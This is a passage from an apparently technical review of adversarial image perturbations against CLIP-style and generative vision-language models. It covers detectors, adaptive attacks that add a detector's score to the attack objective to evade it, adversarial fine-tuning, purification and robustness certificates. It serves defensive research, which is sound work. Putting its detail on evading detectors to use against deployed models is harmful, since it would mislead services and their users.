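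They explain the reversal by the narrow regions off the manifold described earlier. Weak noise leaves an altered image inside its region, and strong noise throws it out. A simpler account may be enough. Suppose the attack moved the embedding by $A$, and strong noise would have moved the original by $N$. If the noise drowns out the alteration completely, the altered image ends up where the noisy original would have, so its drift is

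$$\|N-A\|\quad\text{instead of}\quad\|N\|$$

Suppose the alteration's displacement $A$ has length 0.8 and the noise's displacement $N$ has length 0.6. Under strong noise, the altered image drifts by 1.0 if $A$ and $N$ are at right angles and by 1.4 if they point in opposite directions, while the original drifts by 0.6. Weak noise leaves the alteration working, so $A$ does not affect the drift. On this account, strong noise gives the defender a rough version of the original image, which the defender doesn't have, and the drift partly measures the displacement caused by the alteration.

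Some evidence supports this account. Adding uniform noise of up to 48/255 to every picture raised CLIP's accuracy on altered images from 0.01% to 60.5%, so the noise evidently cancels much of the alteration. If the account is right, an attack that moves the embedding just far enough to change the answer should be harder to detect, because $A$ is small. The main tests instead used 100 optimisation steps to make the classification as wrong as possible within the budget.

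The reversal is nearly absent in two attack-resistant CLIP models, FARE and DeltaCLIP-L. Malik and colleagues take this as support for their account, since training on adversarially altered images should remove the narrow regions. The result fits the simpler account equally well, because the same training keeps $A$ small. Under either account, a defender who already uses such a model gains little from this test.

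### Intervening only when a picture looks suspicious

A noise test doesn't have to end in rejecting the picture. Xing and colleagues used low drift as a trigger for a *counterattack*, in which the defender alters the received picture again to push its embedding away from where the attacker left it:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 4/255}\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|$$

This often restores the right answer for an altered image, but it can make the answer for an ordinary image wrong. Malik and colleagues replaced the trigger with one that adds uniform noise of up to 24/255 and intervenes only if the drift exceeds 0.85. The table shows accuracy averaged over eight datasets, with attacks limited to 4/255.

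| When the defender counterattacks | Ordinary images | Altered images | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 76.1% | 0.01% | 38.1% |
| Always | 21.3% | 70.9% | 46.1% |
| Low drift under weak noise | 61.7% | 69.7% | 65.7% |
| High drift under strong noise | 73.2% | 69.6% | 71.4% |

The weak-noise trigger wrongly selected more than 25% of ordinary images, compared with 9.66% for the strong-noise trigger. Nearly all of the improvement in accuracy from 65.7% to 71.4% comes from leaving ordinary images alone, since accuracy on altered images barely changed.

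A second defence embeds ten noisy copies of the picture, averages the results into an anchor $\bar f$ and moves the embedding towards it:

$$f_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)f(x)+\alpha\bar f$$

Setting $\alpha=1.4$ moves the embedding past the anchor, which helps if the anchor lies only part of the way back to the original meaning. When this setting was applied to every image and the copies contained uniform noise, accuracy was 55.2% on ordinary images and 73.9% on altered ones. With the strong-noise trigger, accuracy was 72.9% on ordinary images and 72.6% on altered ones. Malik and colleagues report that the mean for this type of defence as a whole improved from 68.4% to 73.2%.

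They chose the threshold on the same eight datasets, which may have inflated these results. But the trigger also raised the mean on ImageNet and four of its variants, from 56.1% to 66.2% for the counterattack and from 62.1% to 67.6% for the anchor. A bigger concern is that the mean gives altered images as much weight as ordinary ones. If almost all the images a service receives are ordinary, the more relevant figure is the fall in accuracy on ordinary images, from 76.1% without a defence to 73.2% with the triggered counterattack.

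### Distance from ordinary pictures

A defender can check whether a picture's embedding lies where ordinary embeddings lie, without disturbing the picture. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of measuring this. Let $z$ be the embedding of the received picture, $z_1,\dots,z_n$ the embeddings of ordinary pictures, and $r_1\le\dots\le r_k$ the distances from $z$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours among those embeddings.

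The *nearest-neighbour* score is the average of these distances. The *density* score adds up a bell-shaped function $K$ centred on each ordinary embedding, so it is low where few of them lie:

$$\text{kNN}(z)=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}r_j,\qquad \text{KDE}(z)=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}K(z-z_j)$$

The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far $z$ is from the mean $\mu$ of ordinary embeddings, relative to how much they vary in that direction. Their covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes this variation:

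$$\text{Mahal}(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

If ordinary embeddings have a standard deviation of 0.1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, a movement of 0.05 from the mean counts as 0.5 standard deviations in the first and 5 in the second. The measure is therefore sensitive to small movements in directions where ordinary embeddings vary little.

*Local intrinsic dimensionality* estimates how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance:

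$$\text{LID}(z)=-\Big(\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_j}{r_k}\Big)^{-1}$$

The value is high when all the neighbours are about equally far away, as they tend to be for a point that lies to one side of the whole group. For example, neighbours at distances 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 give a value of 3.3, while neighbours at 0.9, 0.95 and 1.0 give 19. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues compute this value at several layers and train a simple classifier on the results.

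The main reported measure of detector performance is *ROC-AUC*. Every detector gives each image a score and flags those above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more altered images but also flags more ordinary ones. The ROC curve plots the share of altered images caught against the share of ordinary images flagged at every threshold, and ROC-AUC is the area under that curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen altered image scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. A value below 50% means altered images tend to score lower than ordinary ones.

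On a CLIP model with a budget of 8/255, all four measures reached at least 96.6% on ImageNet and almost 100% on easier datasets. Results varied more for ALBEF and TCL, which combine the image and text embeddings in a further encoder. When the attack targeted the combined representation instead of the image embedding, the nearest-neighbour score fell to 51.9% for ALBEF on ImageNet and 32.9% for TCL on Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs. Mahalanobis distance still reached 81.4% in the ALBEF case. An attack can evidently succeed while leaving the image embedding in a fairly ordinary position.

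Hasanebrahimi and colleagues offer a proof that altered embeddings should lie further from ordinary ones. It models an attacker who moves the embedding as far as possible from the distribution of ordinary embeddings. The solution is

$$z'=\lambda(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}z,\qquad \lambda>0$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. This multiplies the part of $z$ along a direction with variance $\sigma^2$ by $\lambda/(\sigma^2+\lambda)$. They describe the attack as amplifying the directions that ordinary pictures rarely use, but this factor is below 1 for every direction, so those directions gain only relative to the others. Their measurements are more convincing than the proof. In one CLIP model, altered embeddings really did contain more of the rarely used directions, and the ten main directions of ordinary pictures described them less well.

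The proof's assumption about the attacker's aim may not hold for a targeted attack. The embeddings of Sabour and colleagues' altered photographs resembled those of the ordinary neighbours of the picture they imitated, so distance from ordinary pictures should be a poor clue to such attacks. Distance should be a good clue when the target is a text, as in *Adversarial Illusions*, where altered images fitted a label far better than real photographs do. Strong noise might catch the images that imitate photographs, since its effect depends on how far the attack moved the embedding and not on where it ended up, but this combination still needs testing.

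### Responses to many descriptions

An image's embedding can be at an ordinary distance from its neighbours and still match an unusual combination of descriptions. Vashagh and Razavi-Far look for such combinations with a bank of 70 general prompts about animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. They measure the image's similarity to each prompt and reduce the results to a profile of 43 numbers.

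Most of the numbers summarise the categories, for example by their average and highest similarity. Others test whether related prompts agree. For this, the researchers link each prompt to those with the most similar text embeddings, and compute

$$E(x)=\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{linked}}A_{ij}\,(s_i-s_j)^2$$

where $s_i$ is the image's similarity to prompt $i$ and $A_{ij}$ the strength of the link. If an image fits "a dog" well but "a puppy" badly, the sum rises. Further numbers compare the similarities with those of ordinary training images, using the Mahalanobis formula within a category. The last group measures latent drift again, in the embedding and in the similarities, under small shifts, mild blur and slight changes in contrast. A small neural network, which the researchers train on ordinary and altered images, turns the profile into a single score.

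They tested it on three CLIP-style models and three image collections (CIFAR-10, STL-10 and Tiny-ImageNet). ROC-AUC was between 91.0% and 99.95% when the detector had trained on the same kind of attack, and between 90.1% and 99.8% when it had trained only on projected gradient descent and was tested on other attacks. Two of the four new attacks, MI-FGSM and AutoAttack, also use gradients to change pixel values within the same budget, like projected gradient descent. The Flow attack is a better test of generalisation because it bends the picture, and the detector still reached 90.1% to 96.6% on it.

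Much of this performance comes from testing disturbed copies of the picture. In one test on CIFAR-10, the category numbers alone caught 74.10% of altered images while flagging 5% of ordinary ones. Adding the stability measurements raised the detection rate to 88.25%, and the full profile reached 92.85%. The extra copies also make the full detector about five times slower than reading CLIP's confidence, at 29 milliseconds per image instead of 6.

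Plain confidence, meaning the highest probability that CLIP gives to any class, beat the profile in six of fifteen combinations of model and attack on Tiny-ImageNet. For the CW attack on the ViT-B/32 model, it reached 99.50%, against 91.68% for the profile. On STL-10, confidence was much worse than the profile, at 58% to 91%. An attacker can also manipulate it easily by stopping the optimisation while the confidence still looks normal. But the Tiny-ImageNet results suggest that some of these attacks leave traces crude enough to find without an elaborate detector.

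### When the attacker knows the detector

An *adaptive attack* is one that the attacker computes with knowledge of the detector it has to pass. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues added the detector's score to the attack's objective:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal L_{\text{attack}}-\zeta\cdot\text{score}(x+\delta)$$

The first term is large when the attack misleads the model, and $\zeta$, set to 0.1, determines how much weight the attacker gives to looking ordinary. The attacker knew the detector but used a different sample of ordinary pictures to compute the score. The table gives ROC-AUC for attacks on the image embedding in two collections of captioned photographs.

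| Model and dataset | Nearest neighbours: unaware attack | Nearest neighbours: adaptive | Local dimensionality: unaware attack | Local dimensionality: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50, Flickr30k | 99.99% | 67.82% | 98.45% | 83.81% |
| CLIP ResNet-50, COCO | 99.97% | 74.47% | 99.54% | 93.14% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, Flickr30k | 100% | 61.16% | 99.37% | 31.56% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, COCO | 100% | 68.44% | 99.98% | 83.82% |
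| ALBEF, Flickr30k | 99.75% | 51.38% | 94.99% | 71.78% |
| ALBEF, COCO | 98.54% | 71.53% | 91.80% | 89.86% |

The paper describes the detectors as robust under these conditions, which is hard to reconcile with the table. The nearest-neighbour detector fell from nearly perfect to between chance and 74%. Local dimensionality held up better on COCO, but for CLIP ViT-B/16 on Flickr30k it ranked altered images as more normal than unaltered ones in two of three comparisons.

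Even the better results may be too optimistic. For attacks on ALBEF's combined representation, local dimensionality detected the adaptive version more easily than the unaware one, with ROC-AUC rising from 74.3% to 89.8% on Flickr30k. An attacker who knows the detector can always use the unaware attack, so a well-run adaptive attack should never be easier to detect. The two tests used different numbers of reference pictures, which may explain part of the rise. The search for an effective adaptive attack may also have failed.

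Vashagh and Razavi-Far compared their profile with the geometric detectors under attacks optimised separately against each one.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 69.2% | 73.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 69.3% | 73.2% |
| Density | 68.9% | 75.2% |
| Local dimensionality | 65.6% | 64.8% |
| Response profile | 79.3% | 83.8% |

These are means over three kinds of attack. The profile did best against all three on both datasets, but a mean of 79.3% still implies that an altered CIFAR-10 image looked more ordinary than an unaltered one in about a fifth of comparisons. It is also unclear how much of the profile's lead comes from a better signal. An attacker has to satisfy 43 measurements at once, some of them on transformed copies, which leaves fewer images that evade detection and also makes them harder to find. A stronger search could narrow the gap.

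The noise tests have been tried less against attackers who know about them. Malik and colleagues computed their attacks on CLIP alone and assumed the attacker was unaware of the trigger. Xing and colleagues make the same assumption in their main tests, and they acknowledge that adaptive attacks have defeated similar defences in conventional classifiers. An attacker could try to pass a weak-noise test by requiring the altered image to drift a normal amount. A strong-noise test is probably harder to pass, because the alteration has to keep working under noise several times larger than the largest change the attacker is allowed to make. An alteration that did so would defeat both the trigger and noise-based defences. It would be risky to assume that no alteration can, because transfer attacks already have to survive differences between encoders.

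### Models that answer in prose

Almost all of this evidence comes from CLIP-style classification or matching images with captions. A generative model receives hundreds of visual tokens instead of one embedding. Bhutani and colleagues found that a few of these tokens matter most, and averaging a score over all of them could hide a change in those few. A detector may therefore have to find a small group of unusual tokens in an otherwise normal grid.

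*PIP* (2024) introduced a detector for generative models that doesn't inspect tokens individually. The defender asks the model a question unrelated to the picture or the user's request, such as "Is there a clock?", and records the model's attention pattern as it processes the question. A simple classifier learns to distinguish the regular patterns of ordinary pictures from those of altered ones. This takes one extra run of the model per image. The detector caught more than 98% of altered images, and more than 90% of the images it flagged were altered, even with black-box attacks and pictures from other datasets.

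These figures don't cover an attacker who prepares for the probe. Choosing the question at random should help, because the attacker cannot optimise for a known question. But if Zhang and colleagues' token-matching attack on Qwen3-VL succeeded completely, the model's attention would be identical to what the target photograph produces, and no probe question could reveal the difference. In practice the match is incomplete, so some difference remains for the detector to find. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues add that the detection method works only with certain architectures and for question answering.

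Attacks that transfer from public CLIP encoders to commercial models may be easier to detect. The service could run the received picture through the same public encoders and apply the noise or profile tests there, where the alteration should have its strongest effect. This would not require access to the internals of the model the service uses. The attacker could respond by choosing other encoders or by optimising the image to pass the tests as well.

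### Storing the meaning in the image

A publisher with the original image can attach a record of its meaning before anyone alters it. Kim, Baek and Park (2026), in *Semantic Watermarking for Malicious Image Manipulation Detection*, hide this record in the pixels as an invisible watermark. They compress the image's CLIP embedding from 512 numbers to 100 and keep only the sign of each, which gives a 100-bit code. A recipient extracts the code, reconstructs an approximate embedding from it and compares that with the embedding of the received image.

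Editing damages the code, so the researchers randomly flipped bits during training to teach the decoder to tolerate errors. The reconstructed embedding's average cosine similarity to the original was 0.83 with the code intact, 0.82 with 10 of 100 bits flipped, and 0.72 with 30 flipped.

The researchers give only one example, an ordinary picture into which an image generator inserted violent content. A classifier that sorts images into normal, violent and sexual still labelled the altered picture normal, but the classifier's internal vector for it had moved 4.65 units from the original and 2.3 units closer to the centre of the violent category. Adding the watermark alone had moved the vector 1.98 units, which the researchers treat as harmless. That is about as far as a typical image lies from the centre of its own category, so even a change they consider harmless moves the vector a lot.

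The watermark is meant to detect visible changes, unlike the faint alterations discussed in the rest of this section. Inserting violence into a picture changes what a person sees, so the encoder is working properly if the embedding moves towards "violence", although Kim and colleagues also call this movement semantic drift. In principle the stored record could expose a faint alteration too, because the altered picture's embedding would no longer match the record. But a similarity of 0.83 corresponds to a distance of 0.58, more than half the distance between two unrelated photographs in *Mind the Gap*, and an error that large could easily hide a displacement big enough to change CLIP's answer. The method also requires the publisher to have marked the picture, and an attacker can start from an unmarked one.

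### What a false alarm rate means in use

Test sets often contain as many altered images as ordinary ones, whereas a deployed service may see very few altered ones. Let $p$ be the share of received images that are altered, $D$ the share of those that the detector catches, and $F$ the share of ordinary images that it wrongly flags. The probability that a flagged image really is altered is

$$P(\text{altered}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{pD}{pD+(1-p)F}$$

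A detector using the full response profile caught 92.85% of altered images at a false alarm rate of 5%, in a test on CIFAR-10 with one model and one known attack. If one image in 10,000 were altered, the detector would catch 0.93 altered images on average in every 10,000 and wrongly flag about 500 ordinary ones, or about 538 false alarms for each altered image caught.

The result depends heavily on $p$. If one image in ten is altered, as might happen in a channel that attackers target, about two thirds of the alarms are correct. ROC-AUC doesn't show this difference because it doesn't depend on how common altered images are. The 90% reported for PIP is a share of correct alarms, which does vary with $p$, so it would not carry over to a normal stream of pictures. If half of the images in that test were altered, the false alarm rate could be as high as 11%. At that rate, a stream with one altered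 image in 10,000 would produce about 1,100 false alarms for each correct one.

When one image in 10,000 is altered, a response profile that catches 92.85% of altered images can flag only one ordinary image in about 10,800 if half of its alarms are to be correct. Common test sets are too small to confirm such a low false alarm rate. In some of Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the detector caught 95% of altered images with no false alarms. The evaluation used roughly 2,000 ordinary images, so that result is still compatible with an actual false alarm rate of 0.15%, or about 16 false alarms for each correct one.

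How much false alarms matter depends on what an alarm triggers. A service that blocked uploads or accused users on the basis of such a detector would be wrong almost every time. Malik and colleagues' trigger wrongly flags nearly 10% of ordinary images, but the model then only processes the picture differently and sometimes gives a worse answer. A service could also use an alarm to request a second reading from another model, or to make a shopping agent check the product's title before buying.

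## Making representations harder to move

A detector leaves the encoder as easy to mislead as before. Other defences retrain the encoder so that its embeddings move less, or correct each image before the model answers. A few researchers have tried to prove that certain changes cannot alter the answer.

### Training on altered images

*Adversarial fine-tuning* trains an existing encoder further on images altered to mislead it. If $f_\theta$ is the encoder with weights $\theta$ and $L$ is the loss, a measure of its error, the training solves

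$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation attacks each training image using projected gradient descent. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to reduce the error the attack causes. Training keeps recomputing the alterations, because those that caused errors with the old weights may not do so with the new ones.

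The loss determines where the embedding of an altered image should end up. TeCoA, a method from 2022, anchors it to the caption of the image's class $y$, and FARE, from 2024, anchors it to the embedding that the original encoder $f_0$ computed from the unaltered image:

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}=-\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta),\qquad L_{\text{FARE}}=\|f_\theta(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\|^2$$

TeCoA trains the encoder to move every altered image of a dog towards "a photo of a dog", whatever else the image shows. FARE needs no labels. Its target for each altered image is the original encoder's embedding of the unaltered version, so the target for a dog on a beach also reflects the beach. This matters for a model such as LLaVA, whose language model was trained on the original encoder's output. Cui and colleagues put hardened encoders into LLaVA-1.5 without retraining the rest of the model, then attacked it with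 changes of at most 2/255 per pixel. Its descriptions of the attacked COCO photographs scored 92.5 with FARE and 53.8 with TeCoA on CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions. On unaltered photographs, the scores were 115.7 and 101.9.

### Penalising drift by direction

Newer methods have overtaken both. Cui and colleagues' own method, textual response-aware guidance (TRAG), starts from the drift

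$$\Delta=f_\theta(x+\delta)-f_0(x)$$

with both embeddings scaled to length 1. This includes the change in the encoder as well as the change in the image. FARE penalises drift equally in every direction, even where it doesn't affect the choice between descriptions. TRAG therefore looks for directions that carry meaning. It takes the names of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and computes how each name's text embedding responds to small changes in the vectors of its words. The penalty is

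$$\Delta^{\top}M_x\,\Delta$$

where the matrix $M_x$ gives more weight to directions in which the text encoder responds strongly. Class names that fit the image count most. Suppose the response is three times as strong in one direction as in another, and the two weights must add up to 2. They are then 1.5 and 0.5, so a drift of 0.1 costs 0.015 in the first direction and 0.005 in the second. With equal weights it would cost 0.01 in either. During training, the encoder minimises TeCoA's loss plus this penalty.

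The table shows average accuracy on 16 datasets for one CLIP model (ViT-B/32), with image perturbations limited to 2/255 in both training and attacks. The attacker had full access to the hardened encoder. AGFT is an earlier method that trains the encoder to reproduce the original model's probabilities.

| Encoder | Ordinary images | Altered images | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 65.6% | 0.35% | – |
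| TeCoA | 49.2% | 26.3% | 4.1 hours |
| FARE | 57.1% | 29.3% | 3.0 hours |
| AGFT | 56.4% | 33.6% | 4.6 hours |
| TRAG | 59.6% | 35.1% | 4.1 hours |

Training used two consumer graphics cards, and the hardened encoder runs no slower than the original. The main drawback is lower accuracy on ordinary images. For TRAG, the averages across 16 datasets understate this loss because they include ImageNet, which supplied the labelled training pictures. TRAG raised accuracy on ImageNet from 61.9% to 71.2% but lowered the average on the other 15 datasets from 65.8% to 58.8%. Excluding ImageNet also reduces TRAG's lead over FARE from 2.5 points to 1.7.

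Both accuracies fall as the budget grows. At 1/255, TRAG reached 63.7% on ordinary images and 44.4% on altered ones, but at 4/255 it reached only 54.6% and 22.2%. Larger encoders did better. At 2/255, the much larger ViT-L/14 reached 70.8% and 49.5%, so extra capacity does seem to help when models are trained for robustness. Wani and colleagues had found no such benefit in models without this training.

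It is less clear that the text encoder's responses caused the improvement. When Cui and colleagues replaced their penalty with one that weighted all directions equally and left the rest of the training unchanged, accuracy was still 58.7% on ordinary images and 34.4% on altered ones. Assigning the response matrices to the wrong class names gave 58.8% and 34.8%. Most of the improvement over FARE on altered images must therefore come from other parts of the training, probably from combining class captions with an anchor to the original embedding.

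Their distance measurements still support the argument about direction. Under attack, TRAG's embeddings moved further from the original embedding than FARE's did (an average squared distance of 0.271 versus 0.194) but lost less of their meaning, since TRAG kept 46.3% of the original model's correct answers and FARE kept 39.7%. For unaltered images, TRAG's distance was already 0.242, so retraining probably accounts for much of the movement. Isolating the displacement an attack causes would require comparing the original and altered image in the same hardened encoder.

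### Correcting an image before the model answers

Xing and colleagues' counterattack needs no retraining, but it has no target, so it can push the embedding towards another wrong description. Liu and colleagues try to give it a direction. Their method, self-calibrated consistency, first runs a short counterattack and then makes slightly different views of the result by mirroring it and adding light noise. It averages CLIP's predictions over these views and uses them to form a weighted average of the class descriptions, $t_{\text{soft}}$. A second correction $\delta$ then solves

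$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 4/255}\;\lambda\Big[\cos\big(f(x+\delta),t_{\text{soft}}\big)-\max_{k\neq\hat y}\cos\big(f(x+\delta),g(t_k)\big)\Big]+\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|^2$$

where $x$ is the received image and $\hat y$ the class that CLIP now considers most likely. The bracket is a semantic margin with a guess in place of the right description. The last term is the original counterattack. CLIP's final answer again comes from an average over two views.

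| Average over 16 datasets | Ordinary images | Altered within 1/255 | Altered within 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.5% | 2.7% | 0.09% |
| Counterattack alone | 59.8% | 39.2% | 20.6% |
| Self-calibrated consistency | 60.2% | 51.7% | 27.9% |

For the larger budget, Liu and colleagues used more correction steps, which changed accuracy on ordinary images to 56.0% for the counterattack and 60.4% for their method. Most of the gain comes from the views. At 1/255, adding only the views to the counterattack raised accuracy on altered images by 8.8 points, adding only the margin raised it by 0.6, and adding both raised it by 12.5. The method took 0.0125 seconds per image, compared with 0.012 for the counterattack and 0.37 for an earlier method that compares 64 views.

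These results look better than TRAG's, but the attacks were easier to resist. Liu and colleagues write that they tested adaptive attacks, yet their attacker knew only CLIP's weights and had no access to the correction. The results on PCAM, a set of microscope images of lymph nodes with or without tumour tissue, show how much this matters. CLIP alone classifies 52.0% of these images correctly, barely better than chance. With the defence, accuracy was higher on altered images (70.0%) than on ordinary ones (54.4%).

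An attacker who knew of the defence could do better by submitting the original image. The attack used the correct label to push CLIP away from it, and because PCAM has only two classes, pushing back leads to the correct label even where CLIP was originally wrong. Part of the defence's success on PCAM therefore comes from information the attacker supplied. The effect should be weaker with more classes, but it may not disappear.

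### Redrawing the image and taking a vote

A defender can also reconstruct the received image to try to remove the alteration. Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Breaking the Illusion* with a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), a network that compresses an image, adds some randomness and reconstructs the image from the compressed version. They made ten reconstructions of each image, ran the model on all ten and took the most frequent answer. They tested this on the altered images from *Adversarial Illusions* and again counted which objects a classifier recognised in pictures generated from the embeddings.

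| Treatment of the received image | Unaltered: right object | Altered: right object | Altered: attacker's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 0% | 62% |
| JPEG compression | 37% | 25% | 0% |
| Small random rotation, shift or scaling | 36% | 32% | 0% |
| One reconstruction | 43% | 22% | 0% |
| Ten reconstructions with a vote | 46% | 43% | 0% |

Even JPEG compression removed the attacker's meaning. Recovering the correct meaning was harder, and a single reconstruction did this less well than compression or a random rotation. The improvement came from taking a vote over ten reconstructions. The vote probably also averages out the image generator's own errors, which would explain why it improved the results for unaltered images. A vote over ten random rotations might work as well, and would be a fairer comparison than a single rotation.

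Akbarian and colleagues estimate that reconstruction adds less than 2% to computing time, because it takes 0.3 seconds and the rest of the pipeline takes 18.3 seconds. This estimate leaves out most of the added time, because by their own description the model has to process every reconstruction before the vote. Ten reconstructions should therefore take about three minutes unless they run in parallel. In a second test, where the model described the images in words, extra reconstructions brought no clear benefit, so one may be enough for that task.

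They tested an attacker who knew of the VAE and optimised the alteration through it. After 3,000 steps, the similarity to the attacker's target mostly remained below 0.19, whereas attacks without the VAE generally exceeded 0.8 in fewer than 1,000 steps. They attribute this partly to the VAE disrupting the gradients. This calls for caution, because a search can fail for lack of useful gradients even when a successful alteration exists. Averaging the gradients over many random reconstructions would make a stronger test. Elsewhere they describe their setting as one in which the attacker cannot optimise through the VAE, and they mention that attackers with full knowledge defeated MagNet, an earlier defence of this kind.

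### What a certificate guarantees

Tests like these can show that a particular attack failed, but not that every attack would. A *certificate* is a proof that the model's answer stays the same for all changes of a specified kind. In *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026) certify answers against changes that a user describes in words. In one example, the gyoza (Japanese dumplings) in a photograph gradually become more triangular.

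The method compares the text embeddings of "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". These two vectors span a plane. The method splits the image's embedding into a part inside the plane, of length $r$, and a part $z_\perp$ at right angles to it, then turns only the first part:

$$\gamma(\varphi)=r(\cos\varphi\;e_1+\sin\varphi\;e_2)+z_\perp$$

The vectors $e_1$ and $e_2$ are perpendicular axes in the plane, and the angle $\varphi$ represents how triangular the dumpling is. One description's lead over another then has the form $A\cos\varphi+B\sin\varphi+C$. Setting this to zero gives the exact angle at which the answer changes. In the example, CLIP's answer stays "gyoza" for the first 77% of the range and then becomes "samosa".

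Real images of triangular gyoza need not lie on this path. The certificate therefore allows a mismatch of up to $\eta$ between image and text embeddings. The answer $\hat y$ is safe for every embedding within $\eta$ of the path at $\varphi$ if, for every other description $c$,

$$m_{\hat y,c}(\varphi)>\eta\,\|g(t_{\hat y})-g(t_c)\|$$

where $m_{\hat y,c}$ is the lead. With CLIP's typical lead of 0.005 and two descriptions a distance of 1 apart, the guarantee covers a mismatch of less than 0.005.

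The formal assumption is that the embeddings of a matching image and text are never more than $\eta$ apart. In CLIP, a photograph and its caption typically have a similarity of 0.3, which corresponds to a distance of 1.18, so $\eta$ would have to be at least that large. The condition can't hold for any $\eta$ of 1 or more, because the embedding has length 1 and the lead therefore can't exceed the distance between the two descriptions. Taken literally, the guarantee would never apply to ordinary CLIP.

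That reading is probably too strict. Much of the distance is the modality gap, which largely cancels when CLIP compares two descriptions. Someone would still have to measure the remaining mismatch, and Yang and colleagues leave the choice of $\eta$ to the user. They concede that the bound becomes conservative when the gap is large.

They also checked whether their path resembles real variation. They measured the share of the range over which the answer stayed the same, both along their path and along a path fitted to actual photographs. The two shares differed by an average of 11.3 percentage points for cars of different colours and 26.8 points for aircraft from different viewpoints. For a baseline that moves in a straight line between two images, the differences were 32.8 and 31.9 points. The photographs are not an independent standard, because CLIP ordered them.

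The certificate covers only a single path through the embedding space and its immediate surroundings. It does not cover arbitrary pixel changes, which an attacker can use to push the embedding in any direction. The inequality would still help if one could prove that no alteration within a pixel budget moves the embedding by more than $\eta$. The method provides no such limit, and accuracy figures for hardened encoders do not prove one.

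*Randomised smoothing*, which Yang and colleagues list among the established pixel-level certificates, does cover arbitrary pixel changes. It adds random noise to the image many times and gives the most frequent answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the leading answer has a probability of at least $p_A$ and every other answer at most $p_B$, no change shorter than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

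can alter the result. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the length is the Euclidean length over all pixel values. With $\sigma=0.25$ and probabilities of 90% and 10%, $R$ is 0.32. If a change is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a small colour picture, this allows about a fifth of one step per value, whereas the attacks above used one to four full steps. The guarantee is also statistical, because one has to estimate the probabilities from a sample, and a good estimate takes many runs of the model.

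Smoothing gives a guarantee for changes in every direction, but only very small ones. Making a dumpling triangular changes the pixels far too much for that guarantee to apply. The semantic certificate can cover this change if the text describes it correctly.

### Robustness to the wrong things

An encoder that resists pixel attacks is not necessarily robust in general. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested six hardened CLIP encoders, four trained with FARE and two with TeCoA, on images without pixel-level optimisation. The hardened encoders reached 34.2% accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of unmodified photographs that people mostly recognise but older classifiers consistently got wrong, and 31.6% on RTA-100, whose images contain misleading written labels. Standard CLIP scored higher on both, although accuracy on ordinary ImageNet was comparable.

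Jia and colleagues compare families of models, so differences in size or design may contribute to their results, but Cui and colleagues found a similar pattern in a single encoder. With TeCoA, the encoder lost 6 points on ImageNet but 17 on ImageNet-R, which shows the same kinds of objects as drawings, sculptures and other renditions. With FARE, it lost 5 and 9 points. Training against one kind of change seems to make these encoders rely more on the particular pictures they trained on.

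The captions used in training can also narrow a model's robustness. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) altered images of six animal classes to make them less similar to "A photo of a {label}". Similarity to that caption fell for every image, but similarity to richer descriptions, such as one comparing a platypus to a beaver with a duck's bill, fell for only 64.8% of the images and rose for some of the others. When they also matched the descriptions to separate parts of each image, similarity fell for 28.6%.

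Zhang and colleagues conclude that such images often fail to fool CLIP when the descriptions are richer. But they measured only similarity to the right description, and CLIP's answer also depends on similarity to the wrong ones. Cropping an image into parts may also weaken the alteration by itself. Still, the result suggests that the alterations in TeCoA's training images work against a particular wording more than against the concept of the animal, so training on them would prepare a model poorly for other attacks. Zhang and colleagues instead attack the average of many descriptions written by a language model, after filtering out inaccurate ones, and train on the resulting images. They report that this raised average accuracy on altered images by at least 3.85 points over earlier methods across 15 datasets.

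### Small differences that matter

A radiologist needs an encoder that ignores an attacker's noise but registers a small lesion. Whether this is possible even in principle depends on how one defines a small change. Suppose the attacker can change each pixel value by at most $\varepsilon$, and two scans differ only in a lesion that changes no value by more than $2\varepsilon$. The attacker can then turn either scan into the image halfway between them, and no encoder can give the right answer for both. With $\varepsilon = 4/255$, this applies to any lesion that changes pixel values by at most 8 steps on the 0–255 scale. If the lesion changes even one value by more than that, the contradiction disappears, however few pixels the lesion covers.

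A limit on the Euclidean length of a change is worse for detecting small lesions. A lesion of 200 pixels that differs from healthy tissue by 30 steps in each of the three colour channels has a length of 2.9, while noise that changes every value of a small picture by 4 steps has a length of 6.1. An encoder that ignored every change up to the length of this noise would also ignore the lesion.

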